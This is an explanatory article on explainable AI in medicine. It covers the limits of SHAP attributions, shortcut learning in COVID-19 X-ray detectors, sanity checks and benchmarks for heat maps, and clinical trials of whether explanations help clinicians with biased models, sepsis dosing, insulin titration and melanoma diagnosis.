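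An attribution also cannot reveal what is missing from the data. Before the experiment, four anaesthetists listed the factors they considered most important. Lung disease ranked second and asthma fourth for predictions before surgery, but neither was important in the model, because the hospitals' anaesthesia records captured them poorly. The lists otherwise agreed fairly well with the model's average attributions.

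According to the University of Washington's *Prescience interpretable machine learning system for predicting complications during surgery* (2018), the team still planned to refine the system and its interface before hospitals used it in operating rooms. Lundberg and colleagues had themselves called for trials during live operations. *Hypoxemia prediction in pediatric patients under general anesthesia using machine learning* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2026) later addressed the same problem and added external validation, but it also used past records.

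### Ordering blood before an operation

*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) describes a later controlled study that varied the explanations shown to 63 surgeons and physicians as they considered which blood products to prescribe before surgery. Explanations designed for clinicians scored higher than raw SHAP charts for acceptance, trust and usability.

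None of those scores measures whether clinicians ordered the right amount of blood. Suppose a tool gives good advice for 80 patients in 100 and bad advice for 20, and a friendlier explanation raises acceptance from 50% to 70% for both kinds. Clinicians then accept 56 pieces of good advice instead of 40 and 14 pieces of bad advice instead of 10, so they are no better at telling good advice from bad. Whether patients benefit depends on what the clinicians would have ordered on their own, and on whether too much blood does more harm than too little.

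Clinicians' trust in an AI is a weak guide to how much they rely on it. Barbu and colleagues cite a study of 223 dermatologists in which self-reported trust explained at most 24% of the variation in reliance. Those with very high or very low trust tended to rely on the AI too much or too little. Usability is an even weaker guide to whether a tool is correct, since a convenient screen can display a wrong recommendation.

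The higher scores may also be due more to wording than to content. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with a simpler attribution method called Occlusion-1, using medical students and members of the public. Participants said they understood and trusted Occlusion-1 more, but format often mattered more than the attribution method. Once the researchers accounted for format, Occlusion-1 kept an advantage only when it was written as text and SHAP was drawn as a chart.

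*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* made the comparison missing from the oxygen experiment by showing healthcare professionals the same AI output with and without an explanation. Adding the explanation made no statistically significant difference to their satisfaction, trust or understanding of how the model had reached its recommendation. Between 57% and 74% had already responded positively to the output alone. These are also opinions, but they suggest that explanations may add little to an AI tool's popularity.

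### What an attribution cannot settle

A clinician who sees small breaths listed as a cause of high risk will wonder whether larger breaths would lower it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP cannot reliably answer such questions.

Suppose, for example, that two models predict risk from breath size alone. Both give a certain patient a risk of 20%, and both average 10% across all patients, so the Shapley value of breath size is +10 percentage points in each. Near this patient's breath size, however, risk falls with larger breaths in model A and rises in model B. Since the attribution is the same for both, it can't show whether larger breaths would raise or lower this patient's risk.

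The theorem extends this to models with many inputs and covers every attribution method that meets two conditions. First, the shares must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. Second, if a model is a sum of separate curves, each input's share must depend only on its own curve. SHAP meets both conditions, and so does integrated gradients, which can also produce heat maps.

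The proof also rests on two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary around the patient's value and some of the comparison data lie outside the range that the question is about. The second is that the type of model is flexible enough to take any shape near the patient and compensate elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can. Under these assumptions, any rule that uses only the attribution to decide between two descriptions of the model's behaviour near the patient has a sensitivity and specificity that can't add up to more than 100% in the worst case, which is what a coin toss achieves. Boosted trees like those in Prescience change in steps, so they don't strictly meet the second assumption, but models A and B could be drawn with steps just as easily.

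A worst-case result doesn't show how often attributions mislead in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested how well attributions predicted whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every test. On some tables, simpler methods did much better, including one that measures the slope of the model's output at the given input values. On images, every method was close to guessing. None of the datasets was clinical, so the size of the problem in hospital models is still uncertain.

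Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials that treated Shapley values close to zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results. But a Shapley value can also be zero when an input matters a great deal and its effects cancel out in the average.

A Shapley value still gives an input's share of the gap between a prediction and the average prediction, provided the reader knows how the absent inputs were filled in. If they were filled in with values from all patients and the calculation is exact, a nonzero value proves that the model uses the input somewhere. In a linear model, attributions also show the direction and size of an input's effect. In other models, the slope is a reliable guide to the effect of a very small change in an input, but SHAP is not.

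For larger changes, the dependable method is to alter the input and rerun the model. This can take many runs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark, with perfect specificity and over 90% sensitivity. Testing one input, such as breath size, takes far fewer. Lundberg and colleagues varied single inputs to draw average risk curves, and found that predicted risk rose as breaths fell below 0.6 litres.

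Even then, the answer describes the model and may not hold for the patient. Predicted risk also rose when patients breathed a high concentration of oxygen. Lundberg and colleagues suspect this reflects how ill those patients were, presumably because anaesthetists give more oxygen to patients they are worried about. Turning the oxygen down would lower the predicted risk but could harm the patient.

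### What clinicians and patients want

Clinicians often like SHAP charts. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a 2026 interview study, cardiovascular professionals praised the bars and colours for giving a quick overview, and many felt that the explanations fitted their experience. One was pleased to see a familiar blood marker of heart failure at the top: "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." This participant was judging plausibility, and a chart that misrepresented the model could have earned the same praise. Another said they did not know what a SHAP value was. Several found the units unclear until someone explained them, and participants asked to see the normal range of each measurement.

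Other interviews suggest that clinicians care more about what to do with a result than about how the model produced it. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The AI experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted guidance they could act on within their usual routines. The clinicians also reported having little legal or organisational support when an AI's output was uncertain or wrong.

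*Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a press report on a study of clinical scenarios, states that physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations. If that finding holds up, a SHAP chart is a poor match for patients' preferences, because it can't reliably show what would happen if an input changed.

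How explanations are presented also matters, although no single form suits everyone. Barbu and colleagues gave five people with healthcare backgrounds the same heart disease model and the same explanations in two forms, a chat assistant and a dashboard of charts. The assistant was easier to start with, and the dashboard showed information about the model and the patient together. All three participants who gave interviews wanted a combination of the two.

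In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026) held six workshops at Geneva University Hospitals with health professionals, patients, carers, students and other staff. Human review of automated decisions emerged as the most critical of 20 possible requirements, with support from 84% of participants. Participants also demanded more transparency as the perceived risk rose, from tools that provide information to tools that recommend treatment. They were volunteers at one hospital, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

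Islam, Islam and colleagues (2026) found the same preference in Bangladesh, which has a very different health system. For *A Proposed Participatory Framework for Explainable AI in mHealth*, they surveyed 137 educated users of digital technology about health apps and consulted 20 clinicians, developers and AI specialists. Users wanted a person to check the AI's advice, and all ten clinicians put clinical judgement ahead of automated output. People with an undergraduate degree trusted the AI less than current students did, which the researchers attribute to graduates thinking more critically.

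The Geneva participants rated how much transparency they required before accepting a tool, then did so again after a briefing of up to 20 minutes on black boxes, post hoc explanations and the limits of each method. The level they required stayed about the same.

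## Heat maps on chest X-rays and the COVID-19 detectors that used shortcuts

In 2020 several research groups published neural networks that appeared to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays almost without error. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt models of this kind and found that most of their apparent accuracy came from shortcuts, which are signals that predict the label in the training data but have no medical connection to the disease.

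Many teams took their COVID-positive X-rays from an online collection of figures from scientific papers and websites, and their COVID-negative ones from the archive of a single American hospital. Every systematic difference between the two sources therefore coincided with the diagnosis, so a network could score well by recognising where an image came from.

DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this arrangement with 408 positive and 112,120 negative X-rays. They also built a second dataset from Spain's Valencia region, with 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative X-rays. All of these came from one region, which made the dataset look safer, but the negative ones came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, over a different period. They trained a network on each dataset and tested it on the other. DeGrave's dissertation, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024),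 includes a fuller version of the study and gives these AUCs.

| Training data | New images from the same sources | Images from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| American archive and published figures | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The first network lost nearly half its advantage over guessing when it was tested on images from other hospitals. Nine other network designs, some built specially for COVID-19, showed the same kind of drop.

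The researchers tested whether the gap arose because the second task was harder. Published figures tend to show obvious disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected person can have a normal X-ray. The gap remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

An earlier study had shown how much a hospital's identity can contribute to a pneumonia detector's score. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), a network trained on X-rays from two hospital systems reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two systems and 0.815 at a third. Ranking patients from the first two systems only by how common pneumonia was at their hospital gave an AUC of 0.861.

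External validation exposed the fault in the COVID-19 detectors but could not identify the signals they were using. DeGrave and colleagues used heat maps to look for those signals.

### How a heat map is made

The simplest heat map is a gradient map. If S is the network's score for COVID-19 and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, the map gives that pixel the value ∂S/∂xᵢ, the slope of the score as the pixel gets slightly brighter. If adding 0.01 to the brightness raises the score by 0.02, the slope is 2. Software computes the slopes for all pixels in one backward pass through the network and colours each pixel by the size of its slope.

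Gradient maps are often speckled and hard to read. They also describe only the effect of very small changes in the pixels, so an important region can have slopes near zero if the score has already levelled off. DeGrave and colleagues used a refinement called Expected Gradients, which gradually blends a reference X-ray without COVID-19 into the patient's X-ray and measures the slopes along the way. Each pixel's value is its average slope multiplied by its difference in brightness between the two images, and the software averages the results over many references.

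Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, works with regions instead of single pixels. The networks in question are convolutional, which means that they scan an image for many small learned patterns. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, and each grid records how strongly one pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM first gives every feature map a weight, the average slope of the score with respect to the cells of that map:

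αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Here Aᵏᵢⱼ is the value of feature map k in row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells. A positive weight means that more of the pattern raises the score. The heat in each cell is then the weighted sum of all the feature maps, with negative sums set to zero:

Lᵢⱼ = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏᵢⱼ)

Suppose a tiny network has three feature maps of four cells each. The first responds to hazy lung tissue and has a weight of 0.2, the second responds to a printed letter and has a weight of 0.5, and the third responds to clear lung and has a weight of −0.4.

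| Cell | Hazy lung | Printed letter | Clear lung | Weighted sum | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 0 | 3 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Top right | 0 | 5 | 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Bottom left | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0 | 2 | −0.4 | 0 |

The top right cell, for example, gets 0.5 × 5 − 0.4 × 1 = 2.1. The software stretches the grid to the size of the X-ray and lays the colours over it, so the viewer sees a bright patch at the top right and a fainter one at the bottom left.

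The names of the patterns are invented too. The last layer of DenseNet-121, the main network in the COVID-19 study, has 1,024 unnamed feature maps, and many such patterns match nothing that people have a word for. For an input of 224 by 224 pixels, the network's final grid has only 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide. The viewer learns roughly where the evidence for the disease was, but not which patterns supplied it, and the zeros hide any evidence against the disease.

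### From heat maps to altered X-rays

The heat maps of the COVID-19 detectors sometimes highlighted the lungs, where the disease is visible, but they also frequently highlighted laterality markers (letters that show the patient's left or right side) and arrows that authors had drawn on published figures. The image's edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart also appeared important, although radiologists do not routinely look there for COVID-19. The appearance of these regions probably depended on how hospitals had positioned their patients.

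The researchers then generated counterfactual X-rays with a method called CycleGAN. It trains one network to make negative X-rays look positive and another to do the reverse. Two more networks, the discriminators, learn to distinguish converted images from real ones, while the converters learn to produce images that the discriminators classify as real. Converting an image and then converting it back must also reproduce the original. This requirement discourages unnecessary changes, so the remaining differences indicate what separates the two groups of images.

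The converters made the lungs more or less opaque, as a radiologist would expect. They also added or removed laterality markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. The converters had learned from the datasets, not from the COVID-19 detectors, so their changes showed which shortcuts were available but not whether the detectors used them. DeGrave and colleagues therefore fed the converted images to the detectors, which reliably assigned them to the opposite class. Together, the changes were enough to reverse the diagnosis, but it was still unclear how much each one contributed.

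The researchers swapped the laterality markers of a positive and a negative X-ray to isolate the effect of a single cue. With the other image's letter, the negative image's log-odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from a probability of about one in a million to about 50%. The positive image's log-odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a probability of nearly 99%. As a control, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score by as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score by more.

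Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, raised the detector's log-odds of COVID-19 by about 6.5. The detector still classified the image as negative, but the increase was far larger than the change from most random patches. Tests on a random sample of X-rays confirmed both effects.

Heat maps pointed to possible shortcuts, but it was editing the images that proved the detectors used shortcuts, as one would expect from the results of Bilodeau and colleagues.

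### Shortcuts that survive at other hospitals

The remaining AUC of 0.76 also came partly from shortcuts. In both datasets, men made up a larger share of the positive patients than of the negative ones, so a network that recognised a patient's sex could use it to help predict COVID-19 in either. When DeGrave and colleagues retrained their network to predict sex, or whether the X-rays had passed through the patient from the front or the back, it reached AUCs of about 0.95 or more even on outside images. They judged that the detectors probably used such information, and concluded that only a minority of performance came from real signs of COVID-19. A model can therefore pass external validation while relying on shortcuts, if those shortcuts also work at the new hospital.

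The researchers tried to remove a known shortcut, the text markers, by cropping each X-ray to its central 75% and retraining the network, but its results at outside hospitals did not improve. The researchers suspect that many shortcuts were interchangeable, so a network without the markers could still identify an image's source from the size of the lungs or the texture of the image.

Better data helped more. The positive and negative X-rays in a third dataset came from the same hospitals over the same period. It had about a twentieth as many images as the Valencia dataset, yet a network trained on it scored 0.80 rather than 0.70 on outside images. Its heat maps put more weight on the lungs, though they still showed some shortcuts. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek says the choice of network had a limited effect while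 better data had "a very sizable impact". He and DeGrave advise every participating hospital to contribute both positive and negative cases.

Results from another group's detector suggest how well a model might perform without shortcuts. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.82 on later patients from the hospital system that supplied its training data, and between 0.79 and 0.82 on three outside datasets. With a fixed threshold, the detector caught only about half of the infected patients. These figures are much less impressive than 0.99, but a hospital could use them for planning.

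Marking the disease in the training images can also help. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) compared a network that learned from whole-image labels with one that also learned the locations of lesions. The extra annotations could significantly improve results at outside hospitals. Adding another large dataset, labelled by software from radiology reports, considerably lowered the first network's internal performance on four of nine diseases.

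### Randomisation checks

The heat maps in the COVID-19 study led to findings that other tests confirmed, but some kinds of heat map barely depend on the model they are meant to explain. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two ways to check for this dependence. One replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back towards the image. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful heat map should change drastically.

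The other check is to shuffle the labels of the training images and train a new network on them. A large network can memorise the shuffled labels, and in these experiments it reproduced them for more than 95% of the training images while doing no better than chance on new ones. If its heat maps resemble those of a network trained on the correct labels, they cannot be showing the relationship between image and diagnosis.

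Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps by eye and with several measures, including the rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps order all pixels identically and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both checks. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative slopes on the way back through the network, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. The maps from these two methods hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using any information about a diagnosis.

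Integrated gradients, the method that Expected Gradients extends, gave a mixed result. A bird's outline remained visible in its maps after the researchers randomised many of the network's layers, because the method multiplies slopes by the brightness of the image, so the image itself shows through. The correlation between the original and randomised networks' maps fell to zero almost at once when the researchers took the sign of each pixel's value into account, but stayed high when they ignored it. A person looking at the colours could easily mistake a randomised network's map for a trained network's.

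*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these sanity checks depend on the images and the task. When a picture contains a single object, its outline may stand out in the heat map whatever the network has learned. The study therefore used images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted the right object in these images and passed. The original failures are thus weaker evidence against a method than they first seemed.

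Passing the checks is also weak evidence for a heat-map method, since a map can change when the weights change and still misrepresent them. Researchers still use the checks as a minimum standard. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied them to a newer type of image network that produces its own heat maps by design, and found that randomising the weights changed the maps substantially.

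### Heat maps against radiologists' outlines

Another common test is whether a heat map locates the disease. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta and colleagues, 2022) compared heat maps from seven methods with outlines that radiologists had drawn around ten kinds of abnormality. The first measure, overlap, is the area that the map and the outline share, divided by the total area they cover. If the outline covers 100 pixels, the map covers 150, and they share 50, the overlap is 50/200, or 25%. The second measure counts a hit whenever the hottest point of the map lies inside the outline, so the same map could score a hit despite its poor overlap.

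Grad-CAM generally located abnormalities best of the seven methods, but all seven did significantly worse than a separate group of radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest short of the radiologists on small abnormalities and those with complicated shapes, as one might expect from its coarse grid. Its maps were more accurate when the model's confidence was higher.

A low score on such a benchmark may mean either that the heat map misrepresents the model or that the model really used something outside the outline. If a detector relied on a laterality marker, a faithful map would miss the lungs and score zero, while an unfaithful map that always coloured the lungs would score well. The newer mammogram tests by Lago and colleagues have the same limit.

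### The right place for an unknown reason

Even a faithful heat map that highlights the correct region can hide a shortcut. AI systems for detecting a collapsed lung have learned to recognise the drain that doctors insert after diagnosis. The drain is in the chest, so a bright patch there looks reassuring. As DeGrave recounts, researchers found this fault by comparing results across subgroups of patients.

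Some shortcuts, such as the sharpness or contrast of an image, have no specific location in it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that can each detect only one kind of cue. If such a network can separate positive from negative X-rays in a dataset, that cue is a shortcut there. The method found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but neither in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. A network that relied on sharpness might produce a heat map centred on the lungs, and nobody could tell from the map that it was responding to blur.

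Counterfactual images can show such differences directly, because a generated image can become sharper or darker as a whole. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) recommend them for medicine because texture and structure often carry the relevant information. But their realism can mislead. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a study of generated retinal images, eye specialists could hardly distinguish the counterfactuals from real scans. This shows that the images were plausible, but testing whether they reveal what a classifier relied on requires checks like those in the COVID-19 study, where the researchers ran the altered images back through the model.

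### An audit of skin-image classifiers

DeGrave later audited five academic and commercial classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lookalikes. Generative networks produced counterfactual images by altering photographs of skin so that a classifier rated the same lesion as more or less likely to be melanoma. Dermatologists compared the versions and described the differences in medical terms. The researchers collected these descriptions over many images to see which features a classifier generally responded to.

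The classifiers used features that dermatologists use, such as the pattern of pigment in a lesion. They also responded to medically irrelevant features, including the texture of the surrounding skin and the photograph's colour balance, which depends on the camera and lighting. A heat map could have highlighted the lesion in either case, without showing whether the classifier was responding to a change in pigment or a change in lighting.

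The method can find only features that experts recognise. Networks can identify a patient's race from an X-ray, but researchers have not clearly established how. A dermatologist might overlook a difference of that sort or have no name for it, so even if an audit finds only sensible features, the network may also use others.

### Concepts in place of pixels

Concept-based explanations start from concepts that people have already named. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) applies this approach to an existing network. The user collects images that show a concept, such as an asymmetrical lesion, and others that do not. The method finds the direction in the network's internal numbers that separates the two groups, then measures whether moving in that direction raises the score for melanoma. Repeating this over many images indicates how the network generally uses asymmetry. TCAV assumes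 that a single direction represents the concept well. DeGrave doubted this assumption and chose not to use the method.

A concept bottleneck model has the concepts built into its design. One network estimates a fixed list of concepts, such as asymmetry and the number of colours, and a simple model such as logistic regression combines the estimates into a diagnosis. This makes image models more like the pneumonia model, which used X-ray findings that people had already recorded. A doctor who sees that the network has wrongly detected asymmetry can correct that estimate and get a new diagnosis.

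Only the second step is readable, though. The network that estimates asymmetry is still a black box and could rely on a shortcut. A useful sign missing from the list cannot affect the diagnosis. Developers also need training images with a label for every concept. As of 2024, DeGrave had not seen a concept bottleneck model in clinical use.

### One image or many

Several teams whose COVID-19 data made shortcuts easy to learn had published heat maps, usually one to three, and noticed nothing wrong. A shortcut is easy to miss in so few maps. If it were visible in one heat map out of five, three maps chosen at random would all look normal about half the time (0.8³ = 51%), but 20 maps would all look normal only about 1% of the time. DeGrave and colleagues recommend examining heat maps across a whole population of images, although they found that this takes a lot of work and medical knowledge.

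A developer has time to follow up a suspicion by editing images, comparing hospitals or collecting new data. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes a tool that can look for problems in a dataset before training begins. A clinician, by contrast, sees one patient's map and has to decide whether to believe one result. If the map highlights a laterality marker, the clinician has a reason for doubt but cannot tell how much the marker contributed to the result. Even if the map highlights the lungs, the result may depend on image sharpness, the patient's sex or a chest drain.

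There is little evidence that heat maps help clinicians. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of medical images, and excluded 90 other papers because no health professional had evaluated the explanations. Heat maps and other feature attributions mostly improved clinicians' opinions of the AI, but their effect on decisions was unclear. In several studies, explanations that used concepts or similar example cases were associated with both better decisions and better opinions, but the reviewers consider the research methodologically fragile.

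## A trial of whether explanations help clinicians catch a biased model

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a trial in JAMA that tested whether clinicians can use a heat map to recognise a faulty model. The US Food and Drug Administration had asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it, according to the university's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The researchers gave 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states a mixture of good and deliberately bad AI advice, and about half of them also saw heat maps.

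The clinicians had to diagnose the cause of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly cannot supply the body with enough oxygen. The common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways. A patient may have any combination of them. Each needs a different drug, so a wrong diagnosis usually leads to the wrong treatment.

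### Nine patients and a planted fault

Each clinician worked through nine vignettes, short case descriptions that included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely each of the three diagnoses was. The Hospitalist reports that they saw two vignettes without AI, then six with it, then one with advice from an imaginary colleague. The AI advice came from a standard model in three vignettes and from a model with a planted fault in the other three.

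The researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to six groups. There were two groups for each of three faults, one with heat maps and one without. The trial's registry entry, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes the faults.

| Diagnosis affected | The model always called it highly likely if |
|---|---|
| Pneumonia | the patient was 80 or older |
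| Heart failure | the patient's body mass index was 30 or more |
| COPD | the X-ray had gone through a certain image filter |

Predictions for the other two diagnoses came from the standard model. An 85-year-old with heart failure and no infection would therefore get a high score for pneumonia and an ordinary score for heart failure.

The scores ran from 0 to 100. Clinicians in the heat-map groups saw a Grad-CAM map whenever a score was above 50, according to BiotechHunter's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*. The standard model's map for a patient with pneumonia highlighted a relevant part of the lung. For the age fault, the researchers had trained a network to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted bones outside the lungs, because bone density changes with age. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the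 team considered such maps obvious and expected clinicians to stop relying on the model when they saw them.

### What happened to accuracy

Accuracy is the share of all the clinicians' assessments that were correct. The accuracy levels for the four AI conditions come from AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data.

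| AI advice | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 73.0% (68.3 to 77.8) | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heat maps reduced the harm from the biased models by 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, which is compatible with a modest benefit, no benefit or slight harm. Even at the favourable end, clinicians would have lost about 4 points to the biased advice. With the standard model, the heat maps appeared to add 1.5 points, which is small compared with the width of both intervals.

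Clinicians were randomly assigned to see heat maps or not, so the comparison between those two groups is trustworthy. Comparisons with the baseline are weaker because the two unaided vignettes always came first, and practice or fatigue could have affected the later ones. However, fatigue is unlikely to explain a fall of 11 points, because the same clinicians improved with the standard model.

Most of the loss was in specificity, meaning clinicians diagnosed diseases patients did not have. The planted faults could cause only that kind of mistake, since each made the model report a disease too often.

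Heat maps can misrepresent a model or hide a shortcut, as discussed earlier, but in this trial they showed the fault and many clinicians still followed the model's advice. The clinicians presumably all knew that pneumonia does not occur in the bones. To use that knowledge, they had to look at the map critically and conclude that the model was faulty, but AuntMinnie reports that 66.7% did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient characteristics. Some may have assumed that the model had found something they could not see.

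### Advice on doses for sepsis

Researchers can score a diagnosis of respiratory failure against the correct one, but there is often no agreed correct dose for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Intensive-care doctors treat sepsis with fluid and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, in amounts that vary widely from doctor to doctor. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) therefore measured how far advice moved doctors' prescriptions.

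Eighty-six intensive-care doctors each prescribed both treatments for 16 patients. Each doctor worked under four conditions, with different patients in each. They saw the case alone or with one of three additions: the doses other doctors had prescribed, a dose from a system called the AI Clinician, or that dose with a list of the inputs that had influenced it most. The AI Clinician was trained on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients.

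| Advice | Average shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Average shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI dose | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI dose with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The shifts are measured in either direction from what doctors prescribed without advice. Both kinds of AI advice had a statistically significant influence, but the other doctors' doses did not. Adding an explanation made no substantial difference. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the recommended dose alone may already have persuaded everyone who was open to persuasion, or that a list of inputs is too basic to persuade anyone else.

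The doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5. Neither a doctor's rating nor a favourable attitude to AI correlated with how closely that doctor followed the explained advice.

Several doctors commented that the listed inputs did not seem physiologically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues see a paradox in this. AI is valuable partly because it can find patterns that doctors miss, but an explanation based on an unfamiliar pattern is likely to look wrong to them. A doctor who dismisses it may be rejecting a discovery or an error, and cannot tell which from the list of inputs.

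Clinicians can also follow part of an AI's recommendation and reject or delay the rest. Sivaraman, Bukowski and Levin (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, observed 24 intensive-care clinicians making decisions on real sepsis cases with an AI that explained its recommendations. The explanations generally increased their confidence in the AI. Some clinicians ignored the advice and some trusted it, but they often followed only part of it, which the researchers call negotiation. For example, a doctor might start the vasopressor but wait an hour before giving more fluid. A study that records only acceptance or rejection would misclassify that decision. Clinicians may also be unable to judge the advice from patient outcomes, since patients with sepsis can do badly even after the best possible decision.

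### Insulin doses and deliberately faulty explanations

The JAMA trial paired bad predictions with explanations that revealed the fault. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) instead gave clinicians an ordinary AI recommendation with a nonsensical explanation.

The main experiment asked eight clinicians to choose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The clinicians chose first alone, then with the AI's dose, and finally with the dose and an explanation, with at least a week between rounds. Three specialists set the reference doses.

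| Help | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| AI dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| AI dose with explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

Accuracy improved by a statistically significant amount between no help and an explained dose, but the further gain after the explanation was added was not significant on its own. Practice may also have contributed, since everyone saw the same patients and went through the conditions in the same order. The gain was mostly among the four junior clinicians, who had one to three years of experience. The senior clinicians became more confident, but their doses hardly changed.

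In ten cases, He and colleagues then shuffled the explanations without telling the clinicians, so that each input appeared with another input's contribution. Experts checked that the results did not happen to describe a rare but plausible case. The earlier benefit shrank and in some cases reversed, with junior doctors most affected. The researchers' benefit score combines the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence, so it cannot be used to tell how much of the damage was to the doses themselves. The change does suggest that clinicians read the explanations, and that a bad explanation can make them use a recommendation less well.

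The regular explanations, which extend Shapley values to pairs of inputs, also have a weakness. Specialists who reviewed the first version objected to items that contradicted medical knowledge, and engineers turned their objections into mathematical constraints. One constraint discouraged the software from listing a rise in blood sugar as a reason for less insulin. After the changes, the ten highest-ranked items included 80.6% of the factors the specialists considered most important, up from 58.6%.

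However, the constraints applied only to the explanation, not the dosing model. If the model did reduce insulin when blood sugar rose, the revised explanation could hide that dangerous mistake. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the revision made the explanations more plausible but did not guarantee that they remained faithful.

### Explanations that dermatologists can check

A heat map can highlight the right place without showing what the AI responded to there, as with the chest drains on X-rays. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, call this the interpretability gap. They tried to close it with a concept bottleneck model trained on features that dermatologists had annotated. The model names the features behind its diagnosis and marks where they are. A dermatologist can then check whether each feature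 is present, although the network that detects them is still a black box.

In their three-phase study, dermatologists were more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the system more when it explained its diagnosis than when it gave the diagnosis alone. A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), examined whether explanations also improved dermatologists' diagnoses. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of melanomas and ordinary moles, first with only the AI's diagnosis, then with its explanations as well.

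Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. With 16 images each, the 2.8-point increase is about half an image per dermatologist, and some of it may be due to seeing the images a second time. The researchers also tracked eye movements and found that dermatologists fixed their gaze on more points when they disagreed with the AI, which suggests that disagreeing took more mental effort than agreeing.

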